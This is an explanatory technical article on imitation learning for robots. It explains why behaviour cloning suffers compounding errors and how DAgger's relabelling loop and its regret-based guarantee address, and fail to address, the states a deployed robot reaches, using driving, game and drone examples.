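# Can DAgger-style data collection cover the states a deployed robot will meet?

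## Why does a robot trained on demonstrations reach states its data lacks?

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. Someone who can do the task performs it while a computer records what the robot sensed and which action the demonstrator chose. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that reproduces those choices. Engineers use it for behaviour that is easy to show but hard to code, such as steering a car or, in an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), gripping a wet cup with the right force.

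Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a robot trained only on recorded demonstrations makes small mistakes that carry it into situations the demonstrator never got into, and the recordings don't show what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The robot acts, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right actions, the robot retrains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats. Whether this loop can cover everything a deployed robot will meet depends a good deal on why the situations are missing from the data.

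### Keeping to a lane

The *state* of a lane-keeping car is the whole situation of the car and its surroundings at one moment, including its position, heading and speed, a wet patch ahead, and a lorry hidden behind a hill. Its *observation* is the part of the state that the car senses, such as a single camera image. A *policy*, written π, is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to an action, in this case a steering angle. The *expert*, written π*, supplies the actions to copy. Here the expert is a human driver, but it could also be a planning program or a stronger controller. The *horizon* T is the number of decisions in one run. If the car steers 25 times a second, a four-second drive has T = 100.

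*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations. One records an expert driving, then uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to predict the expert's steering angle from each image, with no further interaction.

The trouble shows up once one writes down what this training minimises. Let d_π be the *state distribution* of π: how often each state occurs when π controls the car in a given environment, averaged over the T steps. Let ℓ(s, π) be a penalty for disagreeing with the expert in state s. In the notation of Ross and colleagues, behaviour cloning looks for the policy that minimises

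E[ℓ(s, π)] with s drawn from d_π*,

the states the expert visits. What the car needs is a small value of

E[ℓ(s, π)] with s drawn from d_π,

the states it visits itself. In the second expression π occurs twice, once as the rule under test and once as the source of the test questions. Nobody can compute d_π in advance when the physics of car and road is unknown; one can only run the car and see where it goes. For a policy in actual service, in the places and over the period in which people use it, d_π is the *deployment distribution*.

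*Covariate shift* is a difference between the states in training and the states met in use. It can arise in any kind of machine learning, but behaviour cloning itself causes it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that small prediction errors accumulate and push the robot towards states that are poorly represented in the training data. For example, a car's steering error changes every image its camera records afterwards, whereas a spam filter's mistake on one email does not change the next email.

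### ALVINN and the driver who never strayed

Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. He trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated images, which showed the road from many positions and angles, rather than on a human's driving. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already hoped to train on a person's driving, but he recognised that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake.

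In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau had a person drive at about four miles per hour for about five minutes while a neural network learned to match each 30 × 32 pixel image with the person's steering direction. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings held many views from the centre and none from near the verge with the wheel turned back towards the lane.

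Pomerleau generated the missing views in software, shifting and rotating each real image to make 14 more, as if the van had been up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, the software calculated the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. With this data, the van could drive at its top speed of 20 miles per hour on stretches of up to half a mile. Pomerleau could calculate the shifted views because he knew where the camera sat relative to the ground, but there is no similar formula for what a robot arm's camera would see after the arm knocks over a cup.

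A policy can drive off the road even when it has learned its training data well. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes such a case in a video-game version of the same task. A linear rule was rich enough to predict the driver's steering, and the error on held-out recordings was close to the training error, so the policy had not merely memorised its examples. Even with a very large training set, the policy still failed because the car kept reaching situations that were not in the recordings.

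### How one error becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this loss can grow with the square of the horizon. The argument is short. Suppose that in states the expert visits, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Suppose also, pessimistically, that the first wrong action takes the car somewhere the data lacks, and that every step from then on is bad. An error at step 1 then costs T bad steps, an error at step 2 costs T − 1, and an error at the last step costs one. Weighting each cost by ε and adding up gives

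ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≈ εT²/2.

The lecture slides *Imitation Learning with Behavior Cloning* (Fragkiadaki and Salakhutdinov, 2021) compare this sum with the case in which the car starts every step from one of the expert's states, whatever it did before. Each error then affects only one step, so the total is only εT.

Take ε = 0.001, a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time, and T = 100. If every error spoils the rest of the run, the expected number of bad steps is about 5. If something corrected every error at once, it would be 0.1. About nine runs in ten contain no error at all, and the remaining one loses on average half of its steps. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the loss. (The sum slightly overcounts, because only the first error in a run matters; the exact figure is 4.9. The overcount grows once εT gets near 1. Over a full minute, or 1,500 decisions,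 the exact expectation is about 720 bad steps, nearly half the drive.)

Ross and colleagues state the general result as J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, where J is the expected total cost of a run and each step costs between 0 and 1. For the lane-keeping numbers, this allows 10 extra bad steps. That is twice the estimate above because ε in the theorem is an average over the expert's whole run, so the errors could all fall on the first step. The chance of an error on that step would then be Tε = 0.1, and each error would ruin all 100 steps, for an expected loss of 10. Some problems reach this bound, so it is tight. Ross and colleagues also cite Kääriäinen's exact formula for a sequence-labelling task in which each guess feeds into the next. With the same ε and T, it gives 4.7 mistakes.

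The T² bound assumes that the robot never recovers from a mistake, which is too pessimistic for many tasks. Bagnell suggests reading T as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can still do damage. Plain behaviour cloning also does perfectly well on some tasks. In another respect the argument is too optimistic, because it treats each action as right or wrong, while a learned steering angle never exactly equals the expert's. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for some tasks with continuous actions, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from expert data alone has an error in use that is exponentially larger, as the horizon grows, than its error on the expert's states. This holds even when the physical system damps out disturbances. Their ways around it are policies that commit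 to several actions at a time, policies that generate actions with a suitable kind of randomness, and expert data that is spread widely enough.

The gap between the two error measures appears in current systems. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) compares three steering policies at comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software. The policy trained only on recorded human driving predicted human trajectories best, with a mean error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394 for the others. The team then started each policy slightly off its proper line in a simulator to test whether it would return to a sensible lane position. The best predictor did so in 5 of 24 scenarios. The other two policies, which were trained differently, passed all 24 in the same simulator, so unfamiliar graphics are unlikely to fully explain its failures.

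### What it means for data to cover a state

"Covering the states" can refer to different sets of states. Covering every possible state is infeasible. ALVINN's camera image had 960 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁹⁶⁰ possible images, a number with 289 digits. Bagnell adds that perhaps no policy of the kind being trained could handle every possible input, however much data one gathers.

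A self-driving car's training data only needs to cover the states that its policy reaches in use. These are far fewer than all possible camera images, nearly all of which are noise that no road will produce. The recorded states only partly overlap with the reached ones. The recordings may include a roundabout that the car will never visit and lack the verge that it will drift towards. The set of reached states also changes when the policy is retrained, because the new policy makes different mistakes, so data that covered the old policy's states may cover the new one's less well.

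In the strictest sense, data covers a state the robot meets in use only if it contains an identical state. Camera images practically never repeat exactly, so a policy that needed such a match would be useless.

A more useful definition is that data covers a state if it contains a close neighbour. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version of his method that shifts each image seven times to either side in steps of 0.25 metres. A van within 1.75 metres of the driver's line is then at most 12.5 centimetres from a position in the training set. A close neighbour helps only if nearby states call for similar actions and, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out, only if the policy's inputs differ between states that call for different ones. Forks in the road are difficult because nearly identical images can go with a left or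 a right turn, and Pomerleau's first network often swung back and forth between the two.

The loosest meaning is low average error, which is the one used in the formulas above. A policy with ε = 0.001 may still steer wrongly every time it nears the verge, if such states make up no more than a thousandth of those averaged. The average also depends on whose driving produced the states. The comma.ai policy had very low average error over states that human drivers visit, but it failed when started a small distance away from them.

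### The robot's errors and the world's changes

A robot reaches states that its data lacks either through its own earlier errors (*self-induced states*) or because its surroundings produce them, through a new object, person, site or fault (*externally caused states*). As a rough test, a state is externally caused if the expert, doing the same task at the same place and time, would have met it too.

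A van that has drifted towards the verge is in a self-induced state, since a human driver would still have been in the middle of the road. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which position hardly matters. A self-driving car receives its own previous action as an input. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the policy learns to brake whenever it has just braked. If the car brakes once by mistake, that action becomes an input to its next decision, so it brakes again and keeps braking where no human would.

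ALVINN also met unfamiliar states that no driving error had caused and that a human driver would have met too. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other. When he examined the network, he found that it had learned to steer mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left. An earlier network, trained on simulated roads, had trouble at a sharp bend because the real road curved more than any road in its training data.

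The compounding argument concerns only self-induced states. It compares d_π* with d_π in one fixed environment and assumes that ε, measured on the expert's states in training, still holds on the expert's states in use. A ditch on the wrong side breaks that assumption at the first step, before the policy has made any error that could compound. States caused by a changed environment and self-induced states often occur together. The reversed ditch caused the first bad steering command, and the swerving that followed took the van through a series of self-induced states.

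A driving model's failures in simulation may not all come from compounding errors. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent driving models in 433 street scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that each model's steering determined what it saw next, and none of the four had trained that way. They failed in 217 to 349 of the scenes, and between 52% and 68% of those failures were departures from the road or the route. DrivoR, the model with the fewest failures, also had the group's best score on one standard measure of planning from recorded drives, 93.7 out of 100. Drift from compounding errors probably explains part of these results, but the reconstructed images were also new to the models, and Gao and colleagues caution that the results reflect this change of setting as much as the quality of the models. One way to separate the causes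 would be to show each model the reconstructed images along the human driver's own path. Errors there would come from the unfamiliar images, and any further loss once the model was steering would include the drift.

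## How does DAgger collect new states and relabel them?

DAgger's new data comes from *relabelling*, which means recording the expert's action for a state that the robot's own policy reached.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm of Ross and colleagues starts with an empty dataset D and an arbitrary first policy π̂₁, where the hat marks the learner's own policy as opposed to the expert's π*. It then goes through N rounds. In round i:

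1. Run the task for T steps, once or several times, under the mixed policy π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i.
2. For every state s that comes up, record the pair (s, π*(s)), which is the state and the action the expert would take there. These pairs form the round's dataset D_i.
3. Merge D_i into D.
4. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on all of D by ordinary supervised learning.

After the last round, keep whichever learned policy does best on validation.

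*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that the formula in step 1 describes a random draw at each time step, which gives control to the expert with probability β_i and to the learned policy otherwise. The formula looks like an average of two steering angles, but averaging them could cause a crash. If the expert would pass a tree on the left and the policy would pass it on the right, the mean of the two leads into the trunk. The label in step 2 is always the expert's action, even when the policy has control. If the policy steers right where the expert would steer left, the car goes right and the state is labeled "left".

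Ross and colleagues typically set β₁ = 1, which makes the first round an ordinary demonstration, so the arbitrary π̂₁ is never used. After that β has to fall, because a car that the expert keeps correcting does not reach the states it would reach on its own. Even a small β matters. With β = 0.01 and T = 100, the expert takes at least one action in about 63% of runs. Formally, the average of all the β_i must go to zero as the number of rounds grows. The schedule β_i = p^(i−1), with p between 0 and 1, meets this requirement. So does giving the expert control only in round 1, which leaves no parameter to tune.

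The reason to lower β gradually is that the first learned policies are trained on little data. They make many mistakes and end up in states that a better policy would never reach, so labels for those states are partly wasted. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) mix teacher and learner for much the same reason in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, where they train software-writing agents, whose early runs without the teacher often get stuck.

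Step 3 keeps the old data even though the policy that produced it is gone. A policy trained only on the newest round would learn to correct the last policy's mistakes, but it could lose what earlier rounds had taught and might then repeat mistakes from two rounds back. Training on everything selects the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far, a rule called *Follow-the-Leader* in online learning theory. It also makes the policy change more slowly. Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) point out in their lecture notes, *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, that each new dataset is a shrinking fraction of the total, so learning should eventually settle. If all rounds are the same size, the twentieth supplies 5% of the data collected so far. Once successive policies barely differ, the states in the newest data are close to the ones the next policy will visit, and DAgger's performance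 guarantee depends on this.

A single round can still make the policy worse, so the algorithm ends by choosing the best policy from all rounds instead of taking the last. Each policy has to be scored on the states it reaches itself. Scores on the expert's recordings can be misleading, since comma.ai's worst driving policy looked best by that measure.

### Three rounds on the lane

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lane-keeping car makes ten four-second drives in each round, with 100 decisions per drive, so every round yields 1,000 labels. The offset is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, and a drive ends when it reaches 0.9 metres because the wheels then touch the lane marking. The policy steers using only camera images, and it can't learn how to steer near the edge from images taken near the centre. The expert drives in round 1 and only labels in later rounds.

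| Round | In control | Largest offset reached | Labels so far, 0–0.2 m | Labels so far, 0.2–0.5 m | Labels so far, 0.5–0.9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert | 0.2 m | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | π̂₂ | 0.9 m | 1,850 | 60 | 90 |
| 3 | π̂₃ | 0.5 m | 2,760 | 150 | 90 |

In round 2 the first learned policy, π̂₂, stays near the centre in seven drives. In the other three, a small error halfway through takes it past 0.2 metres, where it has no labels, and it drifts on to the lane marking. At each of those 150 steps the expert records a steering command back towards the centre. The car doesn't carry out the command, so the labels extend all the way to the edge. (An expert who took over at 0.3 metres would have saved the drive and left everything beyond that point unlabelled.)

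The next policy, π̂₃, makes just as many small errors, but its training data now includes 150 examples of steering back. Because that is still so few, it reacts late and drifts half a metre before turning back. Round 3 therefore adds 90 labels in the middle band and none in the outer one. The policy trained after round 3 has more training examples from the middle band and turns back at about 0.3 metres.

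The largest offset goes from 0.2 metres to 0.9, then 0.5, then 0.3. The range of visited states widens when control passes from the expert to a policy that cannot recover from drift, and it narrows as the policy learns to recover. The labelled set never narrows, because DAgger keeps the data from earlier rounds. After both round 2 and round 3, every offset up to 0.9 metres has a close neighbour in the data. If the round 3 data had replaced the older data, there would again be no labels beyond 0.5 metres, and a policy that drifted further would have no nearby examples to learn from.

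The example tracks only offset, which is one part of the state. A car that steers back from half a metre off centre reaches the centre line at an angle, which the expert's car never did, so the visited states can cover a narrower range of offsets but a wider range of headings. The example also ignores road conditions. If all thirty drives took place in dry weather, none of the 3,000 labels is for a wet road, because the car's mistakes affected where in the lane the new labels fell but not the weather.

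For tasks with several stages, the set of visited states can keep growing over more rounds. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) describes a robot that folds boxes and hangs up jackets. Its first policy, trained on human demonstrations, completed 6.8% of the task on average. One round of corrections raised this to 50.7%, and a second raised it to 79.8%. Each round let the robot complete more stages, so the next corrections dealt with failures later in the task. Longer tasks will therefore probably need more rounds. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports a similar improvement for folding clothes, where success rose from 58% to 74%, 82% and 93% over three rounds.

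Current systems often change the labelling step. *DreamVLA* (Park, Rasyad and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated humanoid to pick up objects and open drawers. When the learned policy fails, the program restores a randomly chosen moment of the failed run and lets a stronger controller continue from there. It adds the recording to the data only if the controller succeeds. The learner gets whole recoveries to copy, which suits a policy that outputs several actions at a time. But a state from which the controller cannot recover never enters the data, however often the robot reaches it.

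### Forward training and SMILe

A year before DAgger, Ross and Bagnell, from the same group, proposed two other methods for the problem. Both also move control step by step from the expert to the learner.

*Forward training* trains a separate policy for each time step. The first policy trains on the states in which the task begins. The method then runs that policy for one step, asks the expert what to do in the resulting states, and trains the second policy on the answers. The third policy trains on the states that the first two lead to, and so on up to step T. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of state it will meet. But a one-minute drive at 25 decisions a second needs 1,500 policies, and training can't stop early because the car would have no policy for the end of the drive. The method also doesn't apply to tasks without a fixed length.

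*SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) works for tasks of any length. It begins with the expert in full control. Each round trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture reaches, then transfers a little of the expert's share of control to that policy. The finished controller drops the expert and picks one of the learned policies at random at every step. It picks the policy from round n with probability proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), where α is a small number set in advance, so it uses the earliest policies most often. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the policy from round 1, which is plain behaviour cloning, makes 11% of the decisions, and the newest makes 1.5%. The controller therefore keeps repeating the early policies' mistakes even after later rounds have produced better policies. DAgger keeps the old data instead of the old policies and produces a single policy that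 always gives the same action for the same input.

### A racing game and Super Mario

Ross and colleagues compared the methods in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the policy steered a kart at fixed speed around a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. The policy was a linear rule that turned the colours of a 25 × 19 pixel image into a joystick position five times a second. A human supplied the labels. Each round was one lap, which produced about 1,000 labelled images.

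With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. With SMILe, it still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Giving behaviour cloning more expert laps did not change how often the kart fell, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed a recovery. The linear rule was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from which states were labelled. The kart also trained and raced on the same track, so nearly all the states missing from the expert's laps were caused by its own driving, which is the most favourable case for DAgger.

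Super Mario Bros. has more variety, because the simulator generated new stages at random. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and compute the exact result of each button press. The learner had to choose buttons from a description of the squares around Mario. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario right up against one. Under the cloned policy he often got stuck there, and more recordings of the planner didn't help. With the methods that let the learner play during data collection, Mario reached the same obstacles, the planner labeled those states, and the learner eventually learned to get him unstuck.

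On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger got Mario an average of 2,980 units along when the expert played only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that early learners playing without the expert spent much of their time stuck and filled the dataset with copies of one situation. This is plausible because, at five decisions a second, a Mario who stands at a wall until the 60-second limit can produce nearly 300 almost identical labels, while a completed stage produces about 150. If the expert occasionally makes Mario jump, the program still records the wall, but Mario then moves on to something new. The two scores differ by less than 2%, though, which is weak evidence for any particular schedule.

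Too much expert control was more clearly harmful. With p = 0.9, the learner improved much more slowly, and its scores were still rising when the experiment ended. The expert still makes about 13% of the decisions in round 20 on that schedule, so the learner almost never plays a whole stage alone.

The Mario experiment also bears on whether to keep old data. Ross and colleagues tested SEARN, an earlier method with a setting for how much each new policy replaces the previous ones. At full replacement, each policy learns only from the states its predecessor reached, and Mario's progress became unstable. The same setting did about as well as DAgger on a handwriting task, where the program reads a word letter by letter. In that task, the program's own guesses affect only a small part of the next input, so there is much less feedback to cause instability.

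### A drone among trees

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, applied DAgger outdoors to a 420-gram drone that used one forward-facing camera to spot trees. The drone flew forward at constant speed while a linear policy chose how fast to move left or right. Human pilots swerve early, so their recordings mostly show straight flight with trees off to the side. The drone's policy sometimes brought it close to a trunk directly ahead, where it needed a hard turn that no recording contained.

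Relabelling was awkward for the pilot, who had to move a joystick that had no effect on the drone. Without feedback he tended to turn too hard, and the policy could learn to do the same, so the team drew a line on his screen showing roughly where his command would have taken the drone. He also reacted late to unexpected turns, so they let him label the video afterwards at a third of its speed. To prevent a crash from breaking the drone, he could take over or force a landing. The data therefore covers only states in which the drone was still reasonably safe, not all the states its policy would have reached.

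After three rounds indoors among plastic trees, the pilot no longer had to step in. The team then ran three rounds in a park with about one tree per 12 × 12 metres, at 1 metre per second, and three in a dense forest with one tree per 3 × 3 metres, at 1.5 metres per second. In the forest, the second round made the drone slightly worse at avoiding trees, and the third made it much better. Drones trained by other methods now fly much faster among trees. The one in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averaged 7 metres per second, and *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) reports flights with a commanded maximum of 10 metres per second at about the same tree density as the forest.

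After training, the drone flew about 50 metres per failure in the park and 40 in the forest. Early policies in the park sometimes flew into large trees in plain view, which is the kind of self-induced failure DAgger is meant to remove, and later policies rarely did. Most of the remaining failures had two other causes. The average distance was about 120 metres per failure in both places when those failures were excluded.

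The camera's narrow field of view caused 29.3% of the failures in the park. The drone would turn away from one tree, lose sight of it, see another, and swerve sideways into the first. Although the drone's own turn led to this state, extra labels would have helped little, because the image looks the same whether or not a trunk is just outside the frame. The team proposed a wider lens or some memory of recent images.

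Branches and leaves caused another 31.7% of the failures. They were rare in the training data, and even the pilot often couldn't tell them from the background in the small, coarse images. He also hit them in flight. In the dense forest he flew about 500 metres during the demonstrations and clipped only one trunk, but he averaged 80 metres between failures when every kind of obstacle was counted. A branch that the pilot would also have hit is an externally caused problem. More rounds would have added branches to the data only as often as the drone met them, and the labels would have come from a pilot who could barely see them.

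## What does DAgger's guarantee say about the states a robot will visit?

Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger, given enough rounds, produces at least one policy that copies the expert with low average error on the states the policy itself visits. This is the loosest sense of coverage. The theorem doesn't specify which states the policy will visit, and it can hold even if some of them have no close neighbour in the data.

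### Low regret means at least one good policy

The proof treats DAgger as a repeated game from *online learning*, a branch of machine learning in which data arrives in rounds and the learner must commit to a choice before it sees the next batch. In round i, the learner picks a policy π_i. It then receives a loss function ℓ_i, which gives a loss for every policy it could have picked, and incurs the loss ℓ_i(π_i). The learner's *average regret* after N rounds is its average loss minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best if used in every round.

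A learner's average regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy over the same rounds. If the learner's losses in four rounds are 0.20, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03, they average 0.08. If the best single policy would have averaged 0.02, the average regret is 0.06. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret falls to zero as the rounds go on, even if the loss functions change unpredictably. Its loss can still stay high if every available policy is bad, because it ends up doing only about as well as the best of them.

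In DAgger, the loss in round i is the average disagreement with the expert on the states from that round. Suppose for now that the learned policy has full control in every round. Then

ℓ_i(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)] with s drawn from d_π_i.

This formula gives the loss of any policy π on the states that π_i visited. When π is π_i, this is the policy's loss on its own states. These labels were not in the training data for π_i, which came only from earlier rounds.

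Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight:

ε_N = min over π of (1/N)(ℓ_1(π) + … + ℓ_N(π)).

Let γ_N be an upper limit on the average regret. The learner's average loss, (1/N)(ℓ_1(π_1) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)), is then at most ε_N + γ_N. The smallest of N numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one policy π̂ in the sequence satisfies

E[ℓ(s, π̂)] ≤ ε_N + γ_N with s drawn from d_π̂.

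In the four-round example, at least one policy must have a loss of 0.08 or less on its own states, and three do. Ross and colleagues add that it isn't necessary to find the best policy. Picking one of the N policies at random for each run gives the same bound, because the expected loss of a random pick is the average loss.

How fast γ_N shrinks depends on the learning rule. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) bounds γ_N by a constant times (ln N + 1)/N for Follow-the-Leader, the rule behind DAgger. The factor (ln N + 1)/N is about 0.2 after 20 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

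The limit requires a *strongly convex* loss, roughly one that curves upwards like a bowl as the policy's parameters move away from their best setting. The linear rules that steered the kart and pressed Mario's buttons trained on losses of this kind. Deep networks generally do not, so for most current robots the theorem offers guidance rather than proof. A loss that simply counts wrong actions isn't strongly convex either. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) constructed tasks in which the regret never shrinks for any learner that must pick one policy per round from a fixed set. They solve this by letting the learner use weighted mixtures of policies.

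When the expert shares control during data collection, the states no longer come from the learned policy alone, and the bound needs an extra term. If the expert acts only in round 1, this term is 2ℓ_max/N, where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss. For T = 100, it is about 17ℓ_max/N if the expert's share halves each round and about 107ℓ_max/N if the share falls by a tenth each round. In the Mario experiment, the learner did improve slowest under the last schedule, although a gap between upper bounds doesn't prove a gap in performance.

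### What one mistake costs

A low rate of disagreement with the expert is useful only if each disagreement adds little to the total cost of a run. The *recoverability* u is the most that one wrong action can add to that cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

To see how u enters, imagine that the learned policy drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Raising t by one hands a single decision from the expert to the policy. If the policy picks the expert's action, the cost stays the same; otherwise it rises by at most u. Going from t = 0, where the expert drives throughout, to t = T, where the policy does, takes T such changes. Provided the loss is at least as large as the chance of disagreement, the policy's extra cost is therefore at most uT times its loss on its own states. With the bound on that loss, this gives the main result of Ross and colleagues:

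J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1).

The O(1) term does not grow with the horizon. It includes the regret's contribution, uTγ_N, which stays roughly constant if the number of rounds grows in proportion to uT, up to logarithmic factors. With u = 10 and T = 100, that means on the order of 1,000 rounds, whereas the drone had three at each site.

The table gives uTε_N for the lane-keeping car with ε_N = 0.001. The recovery times are invented, and each step off the proper line adds a penalty of 1.

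| After one wrong steering command | u | Extra bad steps, T = 100 | Extra bad steps, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert corrects it at once | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The expert needs 10 steps (0.4 seconds) | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| The car is in a ditch for the rest of the run | T | 10 | 40 |

In the first two rows, doubling the horizon doubles the loss. In the last row, the loss quadruples because uTε_N has become T²ε_N, which has the same form as the bound for behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) states the same limit in more recent notation. The values of the two bounds may still differ, because behaviour cloning's ε is averaged over the expert's states and ε_N is averaged over the learned policies' states.

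The value of u depends on the worst action in the worst state that the policy can reach, so a single unfenced stretch of cliff road makes u large for the whole drive, even if nearly all the mistakes happen elsewhere. Super Tux Kart put a fallen kart back at the centre of the track, so even a fall did not spoil the rest of the lap, but a drone that hits a tree trunk has no such reset.

Choosing a different cost can also make u small. Spencer and colleagues note that u = 1 if the cost counts only disagreements with the expert. The bound is then linear in T for every task, but it no longer measures damage. If the car is in a ditch with its brakes on, and the expert would also keep the brakes on, the learner and the expert agree at every step and the cost stops rising.

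### How many runs the guarantee needs

The argument so far uses the exact average loss in each round, as if the robot made infinitely many runs. With m runs in each of N rounds, the sample may happen to be easier than usual. Ross and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some policy in the sequence has a loss on its own states of at most

ε̂_N + γ_N + ℓ_max·√(2 log(1/δ)/(mN)),

plus the term for the expert's share of control. Here ε̂_N is the loss of the best single policy on the runs that the robot actually made, and the square root is a margin for luck.

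With ℓ_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs in total, the margin is √(2 × 2.996/1,000), or about 0.077 per step. Even if the other terms are zero, the guarantee then allows nearly 8 wrong actions over a 100-step drive. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 60,000 runs. At four seconds each, that is 67 hours of driving, with 6 million labels. A margin of 0.001, the error rate in the lane-keeping example, would take about 6 million runs.

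The formula counts runs instead of labels because successive states in a run resemble each other, so 100 labels from one drive may carry little more information than a few. The runs also depend on one another, since early results shape later policies. The proof requires only a weaker property than independence, which is that, given everything so far, the next run's deviation from its expected loss averages zero. The standard Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then bounds how large the sum of these deviations is likely to be.

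This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't predict how many runs a robot will need. It must hold even for tasks where the loss varies between extremes from run to run, whereas a competent policy has a loss near zero in most runs. The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 laps, when the margin for a loss between 0 and 1 was still 0.63. Ross and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis could reduce the number of runs from the order of T² log(1/δ) to the order of T log(T/δ). For T = 100 and δ = 0.05, these expressions are about 30,000 and 760, before constant factors.

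Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, prove a bound of the faster kind for STAGGER, a version of DAgger in which the expert labels one randomly chosen state per run. If the learner chooses among B policies and the expert's own rule is one of them, the extra cost is at most

uT(log B + 2 log(1/δ))/N,

where N is now the number of labels. With u = 10, T = 100 and a million candidate policies, about 20,000 labels guarantee no more than one extra bad step per drive. But a small neural network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each has 2^160,000 possible settings, and the same guarantee then takes about 111 million labels. The bound allows for every one of those settings, including the vast majority that training would never produce.

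### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not imply that the data covers every state, that the error is small in the worst state, that some available policy can fit the expert, or that the last policy is good. It also does not apply to a car that starts from a different place or handles differently.

A policy with a low average loss can still fail every time in a rare state, as with the car near the verge. If the average loss is 0.001 and the policy makes no other errors, that state can take up one step in 1,000. At 25 decisions a second, the car reaches it about once every 40 seconds. If the state occurs at most once per drive, it ruins one four-second drive in ten. The theorem allows this because u is about 100 for an error that ruins the rest of a 100-step drive, which makes uTε_N 10 bad steps per drive on average.

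The average loss limits how common the states where the policy often errs can be. With a loss of 0.001, states in which the policy errs at least half the time can make up no more than 0.2% of its steps. But a state that accounts for one step in a million can add at most a millionth to the average, so the policy's action there is practically unconstrained. That state may also be missing from the data. The bound includes no count of distinct states, and finding the total probability of the unseen ones takes a different calculation.

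The error ε_N may also be large. Suppose 2% of a drone's images look the same whether or not a trunk stands just outside the frame. The pilot can see the trunk, and turns left in half of these cases and right in the other half. Any policy that uses only the image gets half of them wrong, so ε_N is at least 0.01. More rounds reduce the regret but not this error. They can also raise ε_N, because each new policy may visit states that the best single policy handles badly.

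*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial way around this when the learner's network is too small to reproduce the expert's choices. Its algorithm, OVI, also asks the expert for actions along the learner's own runs, but its guarantee only requires a model that can represent the expert's *value function*, meaning the total reward to expect after each action. If passing a tree on the left is as good as passing it on the right, the model only has to represent that the two are equally good, not which side the expert prefers. In simulated control tasks with ten rounds of expert queries, OVI outperformed DAgger, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's. OVI wouldn't solve the problem for a drone that can't see the trunk, because the value of each turn depends on where the trunk is.

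### Retraining changes the states

Each round of training changes how the car steers and therefore which states it visits next, so the new policy may visit states that the existing labels don't cover. The averaging argument doesn't require a new policy to visit the old policy's states, because it adds up each policy's score on the states that policy visits in its own round. The guarantee therefore applies to some policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last one.

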